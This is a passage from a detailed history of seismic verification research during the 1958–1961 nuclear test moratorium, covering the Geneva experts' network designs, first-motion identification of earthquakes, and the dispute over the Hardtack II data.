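# Seismic detection research during the 1958–1961 nuclear test moratorium

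## What was suspended in 1958, and what would a test ban have to verify?

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961 was a voluntary 34-month pause in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats tried to negotiate a permanent ban in Geneva. No treaty bound the three governments, and they had agreed on no system of checks. This mattered less for tests in the air or the sea, which are hard to hide. A small explosion deep underground is easier to hide because it shakes the earth much as a small earthquake does, and thousands of small earthquakes happen every year. In 1958 only a few tens of institutions practised seismology, the science of such shaking. They worked mostly from paper records that outsiders rarely saw, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. Seismology grew into a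 large discipline because of the wish to police a test ban, in the United States chiefly through a research programme called Project Vela.

### Fallout, the arms race and the quarrel over controls

Fallout made nuclear testing a public issue. In 1954 the United States exploded a device called Bravo in the Pacific, with a yield of 15 megatons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases. A kiloton (kt) is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons. Radioactive debris from Bravo fell on a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Later that year, debris from a Soviet test fell on part of Japan. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that continued testing would cause more deaths from cancer. Edward Teller, the physicist who pressed hardest for new weapons, replied that cigarettes would shorten lives far more.

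A ban on atmospheric tests would have dealt with fallout. The arms race was a reason to ban underground tests too, since a government finds it harder to improve weapons it cannot test. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes conflicting pressures on American policy. Fear of a Soviet breakthrough was a reason to build more weapons. But the Soviet stockpile was growing to the point where it could devastate the United States, and other countries might acquire nuclear weapons too. Both were reasons to seek arms control.

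According to the historian Barth in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, from 1946 onwards the Americans insisted on a working control system before any political agreement, while the Soviets wanted to ban the bomb first and settle controls afterwards. Soviet officials said that inspections without a prior treaty commitment would help American espionage. American officials feared that the Soviet Union, as a closed society, could test in secret and pull ahead while the United States kept its word. Either order required one side to give up something valuable before it knew what it would get in return.

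Both governments softened their positions slightly in 1957. The Soviets said they would accept control posts, meaning manned monitoring stations, before signing a ban, and proposed a moratorium of two to three years. In his *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension*, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for up to two years, but within a wider disarmament agreement and with safeguards. On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the others did. It had finished a very large test series nine days earlier, and an American series was due to start within weeks. In a *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, Eisenhower complained that the promise to stop came in bold headlines and the right to resume in small type.

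Eisenhower proposed that scientists first work out whether anyone could monitor a ban. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that a ban was a political question, then agreed. The scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that an international network of control posts, later called the Geneva system, could monitor a ban within stated limits.

### The terms, and how they wore away

On 22 August 1958, the day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* to suspend US tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He proposed that negotiations begin on 31 October. Under the agreement he hoped to negotiate, the suspension could then continue from year to year if the inspection system was installed and working and if talks on other major arms control measures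 were making satisfactory progress. The first year therefore required no checking. Khrushchev accepted the date but criticised the one-year limit and the conditions.

All three governments spent the remaining weeks testing. The American series in Nevada, Hardtack II, consisted of 37 weapons and safety tests, seven of them underground, and ended on 30 October. The Soviets carried out 19 tests at their Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya between 30 September and 25 October, the largest with a yield of almost three megatons.

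The Soviet Union also tested after the deadline. On 1 and 3 November, with the Geneva talks already open, it launched missiles with nuclear warheads of about 10 kt from Kapustin Yar, near the Volga. Russia's official list of tests, published in 1996, includes both as numbers 82 and 83, and *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a compilation by the American environmental group NRDC, identifies them as missile shots. Eisenhower responded on 7 November with a *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. He said the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue to suspend its own tests "for the time being". The Soviets then stopped as well, so the pause on all sides actually dates from 3 November.

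The moratorium soon weakened. In August 1959 Eisenhower extended the American suspension by two months, to the end of the year, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that developed the weapons, as Time reported. On 29 December he let it lapse. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* declared the country free to test again, promised advance notice of any resumption, and said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. For the last twenty months of the moratorium, the United States was therefore committed only to giving notice before it tested. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

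The Soviet government ended the moratorium on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, when it announced by radio that it would resume testing. It cited the Western military build-up and the French explosions, and fired its first shot on 1 September. On 3 September President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban tests in the atmosphere with no new controls. After two more Soviet shots, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume, and the first American explosion followed on 15 September. In 1963 the three powers signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

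### Who had prepared

American officials concluded at once that the Soviets had been preparing to test while they negotiated. In the official American history, *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), William Ogle also infers this from the scale of the series, without Soviet records. He counts 45 shots in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. (The Russian list has 59 for the year.) One of them, at about 50 megatons by the Russian figure, was the largest man-made explosion ever. Ogle had run weapons tests at the Los Alamos laboratory and cared a good deal about readiness.

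The inference that the Soviets prepared in advance still looks sound. In May 1961 General Betts, the head of the AEC's weapons division, estimated that a test series would take six to twelve months to prepare in Nevada and 18 to 24 months overseas. The overseas estimate proved too pessimistic, since the United States was testing in the Pacific by April 1962, less than eight months after the Soviet announcement. But the Soviets resumed testing within two days of that announcement, so they must have begun preparing months earlier. The pace of their shots does not show when Khrushchev decided to use what his engineers had prepared.

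None of this broke any promise, because Eisenhower's offer covered only explosions, and his own laboratories never stopped designing weapons. Secret tests would have broken one, but the *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President's Adviser on Disarmament*, written in late July 1961, stated that the United States did not know whether the Soviet Union was testing, and that the Soviets could have tested underground with almost no risk of discovery. The Russian list of tests goes from number 83, on 3 November 1958, to number 84, on 1 September 1961, though NRDC points out that it omits most experiments that released about a ton of TNT equivalent or less. On that record, the fear of hidden tests was probably mistaken, but nobody outside the Soviet Union could have shown this at the time.

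American readiness to test had meanwhile declined, though unevenly. The group that had organised the technical side of the Pacific tests for over a decade disbanded in August 1959, which Ogle thought was possibly the most serious loss of the period. The Secretary of Defense ordered his department's test preparations to stop from 1 January 1960, and the Air Force's special weapons centre shrank from about 1,000 people to 14. Fear of publicity was another major cause. Betts warned in May 1961 that news of preparations might suggest bad faith at Geneva. When reporters toured the Nevada site in July and wrote about new tunnels, his instructions were to do nothing the press could pick up. A July *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, McGeorge Bundy, allowed for stand-by preparations for tests in 1962 or later, provided they were "as quiet as possible".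 At the end of August the laboratories still had no permission to drill new vertical shafts.

Contractors had built eight or ten usable underground sites in Nevada under the headings of readiness, seismic research or weapons effects, so the United States could test underground within about two weeks. But it had no quick way to resume large tests in the atmosphere. Kennedy recognized this problem, and early in 1962 he said that a future agreement would need inspection against preparations for tests as well as monitors to detect tests, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*.

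### Why underground tests were the hard case

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere gives itself away several times over. It sends out a pressure wave and a pulse of radio waves, and the wind carries its radioactive debris across borders, where aircraft can collect it. Under water, the sound of an explosion travels a very long way. The scientists at Geneva saw few difficulties in either case. (Tests far out in space were less certain, and raised problems of their own.)

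If a nuclear device explodes deep enough underground, the rock traps the debris and only the seismic waves get out. The United States first managed this on 19 September 1957 with Rainier, a 1.7 kt test in a Nevada tunnel. The test engineers wanted to avoid fallout, which had forced them to wait up to three weeks at a time for a safe wind. Containing the debris made verification much harder, and in the summer of 1958 Rainier was still the only underground nuclear explosion from which anyone had data.

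Explosions and earthquakes both produce more than one kind of seismic wave. The P wave is a pulse of compression, like sound, that passes through the Earth's deep interior and arrives first. Surface waves travel more slowly along the outside of the planet, and each oscillation lasts longer. Over the 3,700 km from Nevada to central Alaska, a P wave takes about seven minutes and the surface waves take more than a quarter of an hour. Until 1963, the people working on a test ban relied almost entirely on P waves to tell explosions from earthquakes.

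Turning these wiggles into evidence takes several steps.

- **Detection** means noticing that something happened. The P wave has to stand out from the constant background of wind, surf and traffic, and analysts then have to work out which signals at different stations belong to the same event. Rainier showed how easily this goes wrong. The AEC first announced that no instrument had picked up the test beyond 250 miles (400 km), then, after scientists protested, raised the distance to 3,700 km on the strength of one Alaskan record. Richards and Zavales point out that the same record contains numerous signals of similar size within 24 hours.
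- **Location** works from arrival times. An event has four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and the moment it began), so analysts need at least four good readings. P waves cover roughly eight kilometres a second below the crust, and a small timing error can therefore move the estimated position by kilometres. That matters a great deal to inspectors who have to search the ground.
- **Identification** means deciding between earthquake and explosion. The one accepted test in 1958 was first motion, the direction in which the ground moves when the P wave arrives. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should rise first at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should drop. To read this, an analyst must see the very first swing clearly, which takes a stronger signal than detection does.

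An event that passes the first of these steps but fails the last is unidentified, and it might be a secret test. The obvious remedy was an on-site inspection, a visit by foreign inspectors to look for traces of a nuclear explosion.

The number of such events depends on magnitude, the measure of an event's size. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit up means waves with ten times the amplitude. In 1959 the American seismologist Carl Romney fitted the records of underground tests with the formula M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. American seismologists also estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were larger than a 1 kt explosion. Barth gives both the formula and the estimate. The other earthquake counts in the table are rough extrapolations based on seismologists' rule of thumb that earthquakes become about ten times as common with each unit down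 the scale.

| Yield | Magnitude | Wave amplitude (1 kt = 1) | Larger earthquakes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kt | 5.65 | 100 | about 250 |
| 10 kt | 4.65 | 10 | about 2,500 |
| 1 kt | 3.65 | 1 | 25,000 |

A 1 kt explosion is harder to monitor than a 10 kt explosion because its signal is ten times weaker and ten times as many earthquakes could be confused with it. An earthquake of magnitude 6.65, which is large but not rare, produces waves a thousand times as large as those from a 1 kt explosion.

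Estimates of the number of earthquakes above the 1 kt level ranged from about 8 a day to nearly 70. The Geneva experts had assumed 10,000 a year, and Soviet scientists later argued for 3,000. At 10,000 a year, a network that correctly identified 99% of earthquakes would leave 100 unidentified events a year, and one that identified 90% would leave 1,000. Only a fraction of these would be on Soviet territory, but any of them could be a banned test, and the Soviet government regarded every on-site inspection as an opportunity for spying.

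## What did the experts at Geneva in 1958 think seismographs could do?

The scientists who met at Geneva in summer 1958 concluded that 170 to 180 control posts would have a good chance of recording underground explosions down to 1 kt. They thought the posts could be used to distinguish about 90% of earthquakes with signals equivalent to 5 kt or more from explosions. Rainier was the only underground nuclear explosion they had data from, and the rest of their evidence came from earthquakes, chemical explosions and theory.

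### What Rainier had shown

The Rainier test released 1.7 kt about 270 metres down in volcanic tuff, a fairly soft rock. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey had set up ten stations nearby, and Carder, Cloud and colleagues (1958), in *Surface Motions From an Underground Explosion*, listed the first motion at nine of them, between about 400 metres and five kilometres from the shot. The ground first moved up and away from the explosion at all nine, as seismologists expected, but the stations proposed for monitoring the Soviet Union would be much farther from any test.

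There was much less evidence at long range. The AEC's revised range of 3,700 km rested on the one Alaskan record. Carder and colleagues explained that seismologists had found the signal there because they already knew the time and place of the shot. The waves were very small, and a monitor who did not know when to look would have missed them. Searches of records in the eastern United States, only 2,000 to 3,000 km away, found nothing.

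Rainier's equivalent earthquake magnitude was also uncertain. Readings from seven seismographs gave 4.6. People feel earthquakes of that size up to 60 miles away, but only a few of the observers two and a half miles from Rainier felt anything, and the Survey's team thought magnitude 4 was a fairer comparison. Other American scientists used 4.2, and the formula that Romney fitted in 1959 gives 3.9. About five times as many earthquakes reach magnitude 3.9 as reach 4.6, so a monitor would have about five times as many events to explain if the lower figure were correct.

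### The Bethe panel

In January 1958 the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, asked for a study of whether the United States could monitor a halt to testing. Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell University, chaired the panel, whose members came from the weapons laboratories, the armed forces, the AEC and the CIA. Lay, the council's secretary, circulated the panel's report for a meeting on 3 April (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, 1958).

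The Air Force already ran a ring of listening stations around the Soviet Union. Each year they detected about 140 underground events there as large as a 10 kt explosion, and analysts could not identify half of them. To extend monitoring down to 1 kt, the panel wanted about 70 stations inside the Soviet Union and China, 43 of them seismic. (Richards and Zavales say the panel wanted 24 stations in the Soviet Union, but the declassified text has the larger number.) Each seismic station would need about 20 seismometers spread over several square kilometres. A distant P wave reaches all of them almost together, while local noise reaches them at random, so adding the records strengthens the signal relative to the noise by roughly the square root of the number of instruments, or about four times for 20 seismometers. The panel needed this gain because P waves are very weak between about 800 and 1,800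 km from their source, and an ordinary station would probably miss a 1 kt explosion more than 650 km away.

Even this network would leave many events unidentified. The panel told the National Security Council that some 2,500 events a year in the Soviet Union and China would produce signals at least as strong as those from a 1 kt explosion. Analysts could identify about 88% of them as earthquakes, leaving about 300 for inspectors to visit. Only about 35 of these would be equivalent to explosions above 5 kt. The panel estimated that the network would cost roughly $100 million to build and $30 million a year to run, and did not expect it to be working before 1961.

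The panel also admitted how far it was extrapolating. Data from quarry blasts suggested that wave amplitude rises with the 1.2 power of the yield, whereas theory suggested the square root. For a 20 kt explosion, the quarry rule predicts a signal 19 times as large as Rainier's, while the theoretical rule predicts one three and a half times as large. The panel used the quarry rule and asked for more nuclear tests to settle the matter. It also recommended that a future international authority carry out its own nuclear explosions to improve detection.

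The panel was more cautious on policy than its reputation suggests. According to the declassified report, its members could not agree whether a halt to testing would leave the United States better or worse off militarily. Richards and Zavales, however, say the panel concluded that a ban carried small risks and large political advantages.

### Two ideas of what the conference was for

The Conference of Experts opened on 1 July 1958 and held 30 sessions over seven weeks. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada formed a single Western team. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent delegations to the other side. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, the last three only read out papers that the Soviets had apparently written. Scoville was a CIA official who had sat on the Bethe panel, and he wrote his account for other intelligence officers.

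Eisenhower had told Khrushchev in April that technical studies were "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets took this to mean that a ban was coming and the scientists would work out the details. The Americans meant that the scientists would find out whether a ban was possible. The two delegations reflected the difference. The Soviet team, under the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The State Department sent three fairly junior observers. James Fisk, the American chairman, had no declared position on a ban, and Barth describes his two colleagues as an opponent, Ernest Lawrence, and a moderate supporter, Robert Bacher. (Lawrence fell ill, went home and died soon afterwards.)

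The delegates spent the first two days on the agenda. The Soviets wanted a promise that testing would end if the conference succeeded. The West refused, and the Soviets gave way after asking for a day's delay.

Secretary of State Dulles had told reporters that he foresaw no need to give the American scientists political guidance. This was a mistake, because no network can detect every test, and somebody had to decide how small a test it was acceptable to miss. Jacobson and Stein found that nobody had told the American scientists what risks their government would accept. Many of the scientists did not realise at first that diplomats would negotiate from what they wrote.

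The seismic discussions were difficult from the start. The two sides measured seismic waves on different scales. The Americans argued from a single explosion, Rainier, and the Soviets from theory and TNT explosions. The Soviet Nobel laureate Semenov amused the Western scientists by remarking that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories.

### How first motion was supposed to work

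Both sides agreed in the end to rely on first motion. The procedure had four steps.

1. Analysts locate the event.
2. At each station they read which way the ground moved first.
3. They plot these readings on a map around the source. An earthquake pushes outwards in two opposite quarters of the compass, where the readings should be upward, and pulls inwards in the other two.
4. If any station has a clear downward first motion, they classify the event as an earthquake. If every station has an upward one, the event stays unidentified.

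The method could therefore show that an event was an earthquake but never that it was an explosion, since the stations might all lie where an earthquake first pushes the ground outward, as an explosion does. When the experts spoke of identifying 90% of events, they meant recognising 90% of earthquakes as earthquakes. A nuclear test would be among the events left unidentified, and only inspectors could prove what it was.

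Identifying earthquakes depended on the number and placing of stations. If each station had an even chance of lying in a quarter where the first motion was a push or a pull, a single station would fail to identify half of all earthquakes, and five would miss only one in 32. This calculation is idealised, because real stations bunch together on one side of an event or sit where the first swing is faint. The Western scientists asked for strong, readable first motions at five or more well-placed stations, and said this would identify 90% of earthquakes.

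The signal also had to stand well above the noise. In the Bethe panel's report, the technical director of the Air Force detection system, Doyle Northrup, had already doubted that first motion would be much use at long range below 5 kt. Northrup was at Geneva too. (Later research was harder still on the method.)

The Soviets proposed to increase the number of seismic stations by including existing ones, which the host country would run. The Western scientists objected that anyone could reverse a seismograph's record by switching a few wires, so that an upward first motion appeared as a downward one. Under the rules of first motion, one or two reversed records could make an explosion look like an earthquake, so a country could disguise a test without erasing the signal.

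### Three networks

Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts. He apparently based their spacing on how far away instruments can detect the sound of an explosion in the air, which is farther than the useful range for seismic waves. For underground tests, he relied on the existing stations and on features of the seismic record, other than first motion, that the West considered unproven.

Two young American physicists, Harold Brown of the Livermore weapons laboratory and Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked backward from the performance they required. To detect first motion at five posts and achieve 90% identification at 1 kt, they calculated that a network would need about 650 posts. The Americans presented this as a calculation, not a proposal. Fedorov made clear that his government would never accept such a network.

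On 5 August Sir William Penney, the leading British scientist, read out a compromise that kept the American method and raised the target to 5 kt.

| Design | Posts | Underground events identified |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | 5% at 1 kt, 50% at 5 kt, 90% at 20 kt (Western estimate) |
| American | about 650 | 90% at 1 kt |
| Penney | 160–170 on land, about 10 ships | about 90% at 5 kt, few at 1 kt |

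Because the posts have to cover an area, halving the distance between them requires four times as many, which is roughly the increase from Penney's network to the American one.

Fisk suggested a report that set out all three designs with their strengths and limits. Fedorov would accept only a report that recommended a single design, which would commit governments much more firmly. Fisk tried desperately to learn whether Washington considered the risk in Penney's network acceptable, but got no answer. On 11 August the two sides agreed to recommend Penney's network anyway.

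Under what became the Geneva system, posts would stand about 1,000 km apart in earthquake regions and up to 3,500 km apart in quiet parts of the oceans, each with about ten seismometers and 30 or so specialists. By Scoville's count, 15 to 20 posts would be in the Soviet Union, so it was agreeing in principle to 450 or more monitoring staff on its territory. He regarded this as a major concession, since the Soviets had reckoned that 130 posts would be enough to monitor 5 kt explosions.

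The UN's *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958) concluded that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, "with certain capabilities and limitations". Most public attention went to the conclusion, not the qualification. The main limitation was that 20 to 100 events a year of about 5 kt or more would remain unidentified. According to Richards and Zavales, 20 was the Soviet estimate and 100 the American one. The Soviet figure is hard to believe, because the Bethe panel had expected 35 such events in the Soviet Union and China alone, even with a denser network. Less than five months later, American negotiators returned to Geneva with new test data and a lower estimate of what the system could do.

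### What the experts left open

The experts agreed that the international control organisation would send inspectors to suspicious sites, but they did not settle whether each visit would be automatic or need a separate decision. They wrote that when the organisation could not identify an event that might be an explosion, it "can send an inspection group to the site". Western readers could take this as a right to inspect every unidentified event, though the word "can" let Soviet readers argue that inspection was not required. The Western scientists had originally wanted any unexplained signal above a certain size to trigger a visit automatically, but they did not follow up with detailed proposals, partly because the Soviets objected and partly because time and data were short. The Soviets preferred to decide case by case, with a veto for each member, and the diplomats were still arguing about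 this years later.

They also left open who would work at the posts. Fedorov thought one or two foreign controllers at each would be enough. The Western scientists refused to discuss this because it was a political question. But their objection to Soviet-run stations depended on who had access to the wiring, so the choice of staff would determine how far anyone could trust the records.

Inspection would be hard. The seismic stations could locate an event only to within about five miles, so inspectors would have to search about 200 square kilometres. The Rainier test had left no detectable radioactivity on the surface. Its solid debris lay deep in the rock, in a shell about 17 metres in radius, and inspectors could reach such debris only by drilling in the right place.

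The experts spent very little time on deliberate concealment. Bethe presented a paper arguing that a tester could not greatly weaken an explosion's seismic waves, although he and Brown had written that spring that a large underground chamber might cut the signal tenfold. Brown, Latter and Northrup described other ways to hide or disguise a test, which the final report mentions in passing. The Soviets tended to ridicule such ideas, and the Americans sometimes weakened their own case. One cited a success in suppressing an explosion's radio signal, then had to admit that the bomb had been 75 feet underground.

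### Teller and the bootlegger

Teller thought the West had walked into a trap. He complained that the scientists at Geneva had understated the limits of the system and ignored deliberate evasion. He compared a test ban to Prohibition, saying that in a contest with the police, "the bootlegger has a great advantage". His complaint was closer to the truth about Geneva than about the Bethe panel, which he had criticized in the same way. He was wrong about the panel, since Lay's copy of its report has a whole appendix on concealing underground tests.

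Scoville defended the control system, arguing that it did not have to catch every test if it made a violator afraid of being caught. Inspectors would visit all the unidentified events above 5 kt and a random sample of the smaller ones. He also doubted that the Soviets meant to cheat, because they had pressed for a system that worked down to 1 kt, and a government planning secret tests would have welcomed a weaker one. He expected them to renounce an agreement openly rather than risk exposure, which is roughly how they left the moratorium in 1961.

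The Bethe panel's figures give a rough idea of how strong this deterrent would have been. They imply about 265 unidentified events a year between 1 and 5 kt in the Soviet Union and China. If inspectors visited 30 of these at random, they would have about an 11% chance of visiting the site of a single hidden test of that size, and about a 45% chance of visiting at least one site from a series of five. They would then still have to find the debris. So Teller was right that a country could probably get away with a single small test, but Scoville's argument for deterrence was stronger for a series. Scoville conceded that without inspection, the Geneva system could not prevent deep underground tests of even moderate size.

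## Why did new test data make detection look harder?

In the last weeks before the moratorium, the United States fired several nuclear devices underground in Nevada in the Hardtack II series. American seismologists compared the records with what the Geneva experts had assumed in August and found the signals weaker than expected. They concluded that the Geneva system could identify 90% of earthquakes only above the equivalent of about 20 kt, four times the experts' figure. A year later, Soviet scientists studied the same explosions and concluded that monitoring would be easier than the experts had thought.

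### What Hardtack II recorded

Historians disagree about the number of underground shots. Barth counts seven and says that five produced significant seismic waves. Jacobson and Stein count eight, as do Richards and Zavales, and both pairs say that only two were useful for judging the Geneva system. The figures of five and two are probably compatible, because nearby stations could measure small shots, but only Logan (5 kt, 16 October) and Blanca (30 October) were strong enough to test distant stations. The Americans used one of the small shots, the 72-ton Tamalpais, to work out how magnitude rises with yield. Barth gives Blanca's yield as 22 kt and the others give 19 kt, but this changes the expected magnitude by at most 0.06 units, far less than the error in measuring any of these explosions.

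The magnitudes of Logan and Blanca, 4.4 and 4.8, were averages from seventeen stations, ten of them permanent and seven set up specially by the Americans. Seven of the permanent stations had also recorded Rainier. Those seven alone would have given 4.6 and 5.0, so they evidently read about 0.2 too high.

The new data exposed a mistake in estimating the magnitude of the Rainier test. Analysts had averaged readings from the seven stations that recorded it and ignored three others, within the same distance, that had recorded nothing. Stations detect a faint explosion mainly where the local rock or chance makes the signal strong, so averaging only the stations that detected it gives too high a magnitude. Seismologists lowered Rainier's magnitude from the 4.25 used at Geneva to 4.06. Each figure had a margin of error of 0.4, about twice the correction.

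A drop of 0.2 in magnitude means the waves were about 60% as large as expected. If earthquakes become ten times as common with each one-unit decrease in magnitude, the drop also means that about 1.6 times as many earthquakes could be confused with an explosion of a given yield. American officials called this increase "about double".

The second finding was that first motion was harder to identify than the Geneva experts had assumed. An explosion's first swing moves the ground up, and the next moves it down. If background noise hides the upward swing, an analyst may mistake the downward swing for the start of the signal and classify the explosion as an earthquake. The Geneva experts had assumed that the first swing needed to be twice as large as the noise, though some scientists had always thought this was too low. After Logan and Blanca, American seismologists raised the requirement to three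 times. Beyond about 2,000 km, the first swing was also smaller relative to the rest of the signal than expected.

A rough calculation shows how these changes could raise the 90% level from 5 kt to 20 kt. Assuming that amplitude rises in proportion to yield, if the signal is only 60% as strong and must be one and a half times as large relative to the noise, the explosion has to be two and a half times as big. That raises the level to about 12 kt. The weak first swings at long range presumably account for the rest.

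### How the new estimate reached the negotiators

American scientists finished their first analysis in Geneva shortly after Thanksgiving and briefed the chief American and British negotiators, James Wadsworth and David Ormsby-Gore, for an hour. According to Jacobson and Stein, neither the scientists nor the diplomats thought the results very significant, and the scientists regarded the changes as within experimental error.

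The results came to seem more serious as government advisers in Washington reviewed them. The Air Force's detection organisation convened a group of seismologists, who concluded that what the Geneva experts had said about 5 kt applied "more nearly to about 20 KT", though they called their own data inadequate. The President's Science Advisory Committee, which advised Eisenhower, then approved the analysis, but some of its members later felt they had acted too hastily.

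The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* describes a meeting on 30 December 1958 at which senior officials decided what to do. James Fisk, who had led the Western scientists at Geneva, told them that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, but that further tests might raise or lower the estimates. He also said that the ability to identify explosions had changed, while the ability to detect them had changed little.

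Officials had reasons to hurry. Some reporters already knew about the data, and opponents of a ban could leak more. Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, thought that publishing before telling the Soviets would make American motives look doubtful. Eisenhower wanted to tell both the Soviets and the public the truth. But Jacobson and Stein say that some State Department officials saw no chance of the agencies agreeing on reasonable proposals to accompany the data, so Wadsworth presented the findings on 5 January 1959 with no plan for adapting the Geneva system. (A panel under Lloyd Berkner had only just begun to look for improvements.)

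Wadsworth had told the December meeting that the Soviets would be suspicious at first but would probably accept the data as accurate. He was too optimistic. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused the Americans of trying to justify ten times as many inspection teams. He also argued that negotiators needed a fixed basis, since somebody could always discover new information, and that the future control organisation could deal with the new data. His objection to reopening the subject every few months was reasonable, but accepting it would have meant the West signing an agreement based on an estimate that its own scientists no longer believed.

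Macmillan did not preserve Fisk's distinction between detection and identification when he told the House of Commons on 22 January that the new information threw doubt on the system's ability "to detect underground explosions of low yield" (Hansard, 1959). A listener could easily have concluded that such explosions would now go unnoticed, but the American scientists mainly worried that stations would record them and analysts would be unable to tell them from earthquakes.

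### Romney's 700 to 3,000

The Geneva experts had expected 20 to 100 unidentified events of about 5 kt or more a year. In January the Americans said the true number would be at least ten times as large, or 200 to 1,000.

Doubling the number of earthquakes could multiply the unidentified ones by ten because the network would also identify a smaller share of them. In 1958 Western scientists had estimated that the weaker Soviet design would identify 90% of events at 20 kt and 50% at 5 kt. If the Geneva system now performed only that well, the unidentified share at 5 kt would rise from 10% to 50%. A share five times as large, applied to twice as many earthquakes, gives ten times as many unidentified ones.

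Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who had led the evaluation, went further on 28 January. He told a Senate subcommittee that the increase was closer to a factor of 15, and that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from explosions of 5 kt. At least 100 of these would be in the Soviet Union and China. Jacobson and Stein put the upper figure for the two countries at 600, while Richards and Zavales put it at 500.

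Fifteen times the experts' figure of 20 to 100 would be 300 to 1,500, about half of what Romney told the senators, so he must have started from a higher number or changed another assumption.

Richards and Zavales point out that his estimate combined answers to three separate questions.

- **How many earthquakes are there?** Romney put the number of magnitude 4 or more at about 20,000 a year worldwide.
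- **How small an event could the network handle?** He thought it could reliably detect events only down to a magnitude of about 4 to 4.5.
- **What magnitude does an explosion of a given yield have?** He had only Rainier and the Hardtack II shots to go on.

An error in any one of these would carry through to the final count, and errors in the same direction would multiply. Hardtack II bore mainly on the third question and partly on the second. It could not improve anybody's knowledge of how many small earthquakes occur in Siberia. (Later data showed that Romney's estimate was far too high.)

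### Technical Working Group II

The Soviet Union refused for ten months to discuss the data. In November 1959, Tsarapkin agreed that scientists could consider them while drafting rules for on-site inspections. The scientists met in Geneva from 25 November to 18 December as Technical Working Group II, the second technical conference of the year.

Fisk again led the Americans, who included Romney, the seismologist Frank Press of Caltech, the physicists Hans Bethe and Wolfgang Panofsky, and the Princeton statistician John Tukey. Yevgeny Fedorov again led the Soviet side, with the seismologist Yuri Riznichenko and the instrument expert Ivan Pasechnik. Fedorov said the Soviet Union had not carried out any underground nuclear tests, so it could contribute only its recordings of the American ones. The Americans therefore supplied most of the data, and the Soviet delegates made most of the criticisms.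 The Americans had done little further analysis since January.

The American delegation had instructions to update the estimate of what the Geneva system could do, discuss improvements, look for ways to tell earthquakes from explosions, and agree on criteria for inspections. Fedorov's delegation had come to protect the 1958 report, which he treated as legally binding. He regarded its conclusions as scientific facts and the new American findings as merely "views".

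#### The Benioff seismograph

Most of the Hardtack II records came from the Benioff seismograph, an American instrument for recording short-period waves, which matter most for P waves. The Soviets objected that the 1958 experts had recommended a better instrument. Pasechnik argued that the Benioff also distorted signals. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph, Soviet ones included, met the 1958 specification. Harold Brown, who had helped design the 650-post network at the first conference, added that the standard Soviet instrument was inferior to the Benioff.

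In the second week the delegates discovered that the English and Russian texts of the 1958 report differed. Each side could read the specification as describing the kind of instrument its own stations used. The only American expert in 1958 who spoke fluent Russian had left Geneva before the final texts were ready.

The Americans then built a seismograph to the Soviet reading of the specification and, on 9 December, installed it in Oklahoma next to an instrument like those used for Hardtack II. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the new seismograph showed its first motion considerably less clearly than the other instrument did.

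The evidence from one earthquake was limited but relevant. The Soviets were right that the instruments differed from those the experts had recommended, and the Americans admitted this. But the objection would have helped the Soviet case only if the recommended instrument was better at showing first motion, and in Oklahoma it was worse. The Soviet scientists continued to call the Hardtack II records irrelevant.

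#### Which stations should count?

A stronger Soviet objection was to the averaging of magnitudes. Fewer than 30 of the American stations that recorded Logan and Blanca had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, and their readings varied widely.

Some of this scatter has a physical cause. Hundreds of kilometres down, seismic waves pass through a layer that slows them and spreads them out, so they reach the surface weakly, or not at all, between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 km from the source. Beyond that they become strong again. Seismologists call the weak region the shadow zone.

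Riznichenko left out every station between 1,100 and 2,500 km. He also wanted to drop two stations in southern California, Woody and Barrett, whose readings were far lower than the others. With these changes, the Soviet average magnitude for Blanca was 5.1, compared with the American average of 4.8. The difference corresponds to waves twice as large and half as many comparable earthquakes.

He had a point about the shadow zone. Magnitude is supposed to describe the source, so seismologists correct each reading for distance. If the correction ignores the shadow, stations inside it will make every event look too small. That would do no harm if seismologists had measured the world's earthquakes with the same mixture of stations as the explosions, because the magnitudes of both would be too low by the same amount. But if they had measured the earthquakes mainly from farther away, the comparison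 would overstate how many earthquakes were as large as a given explosion.

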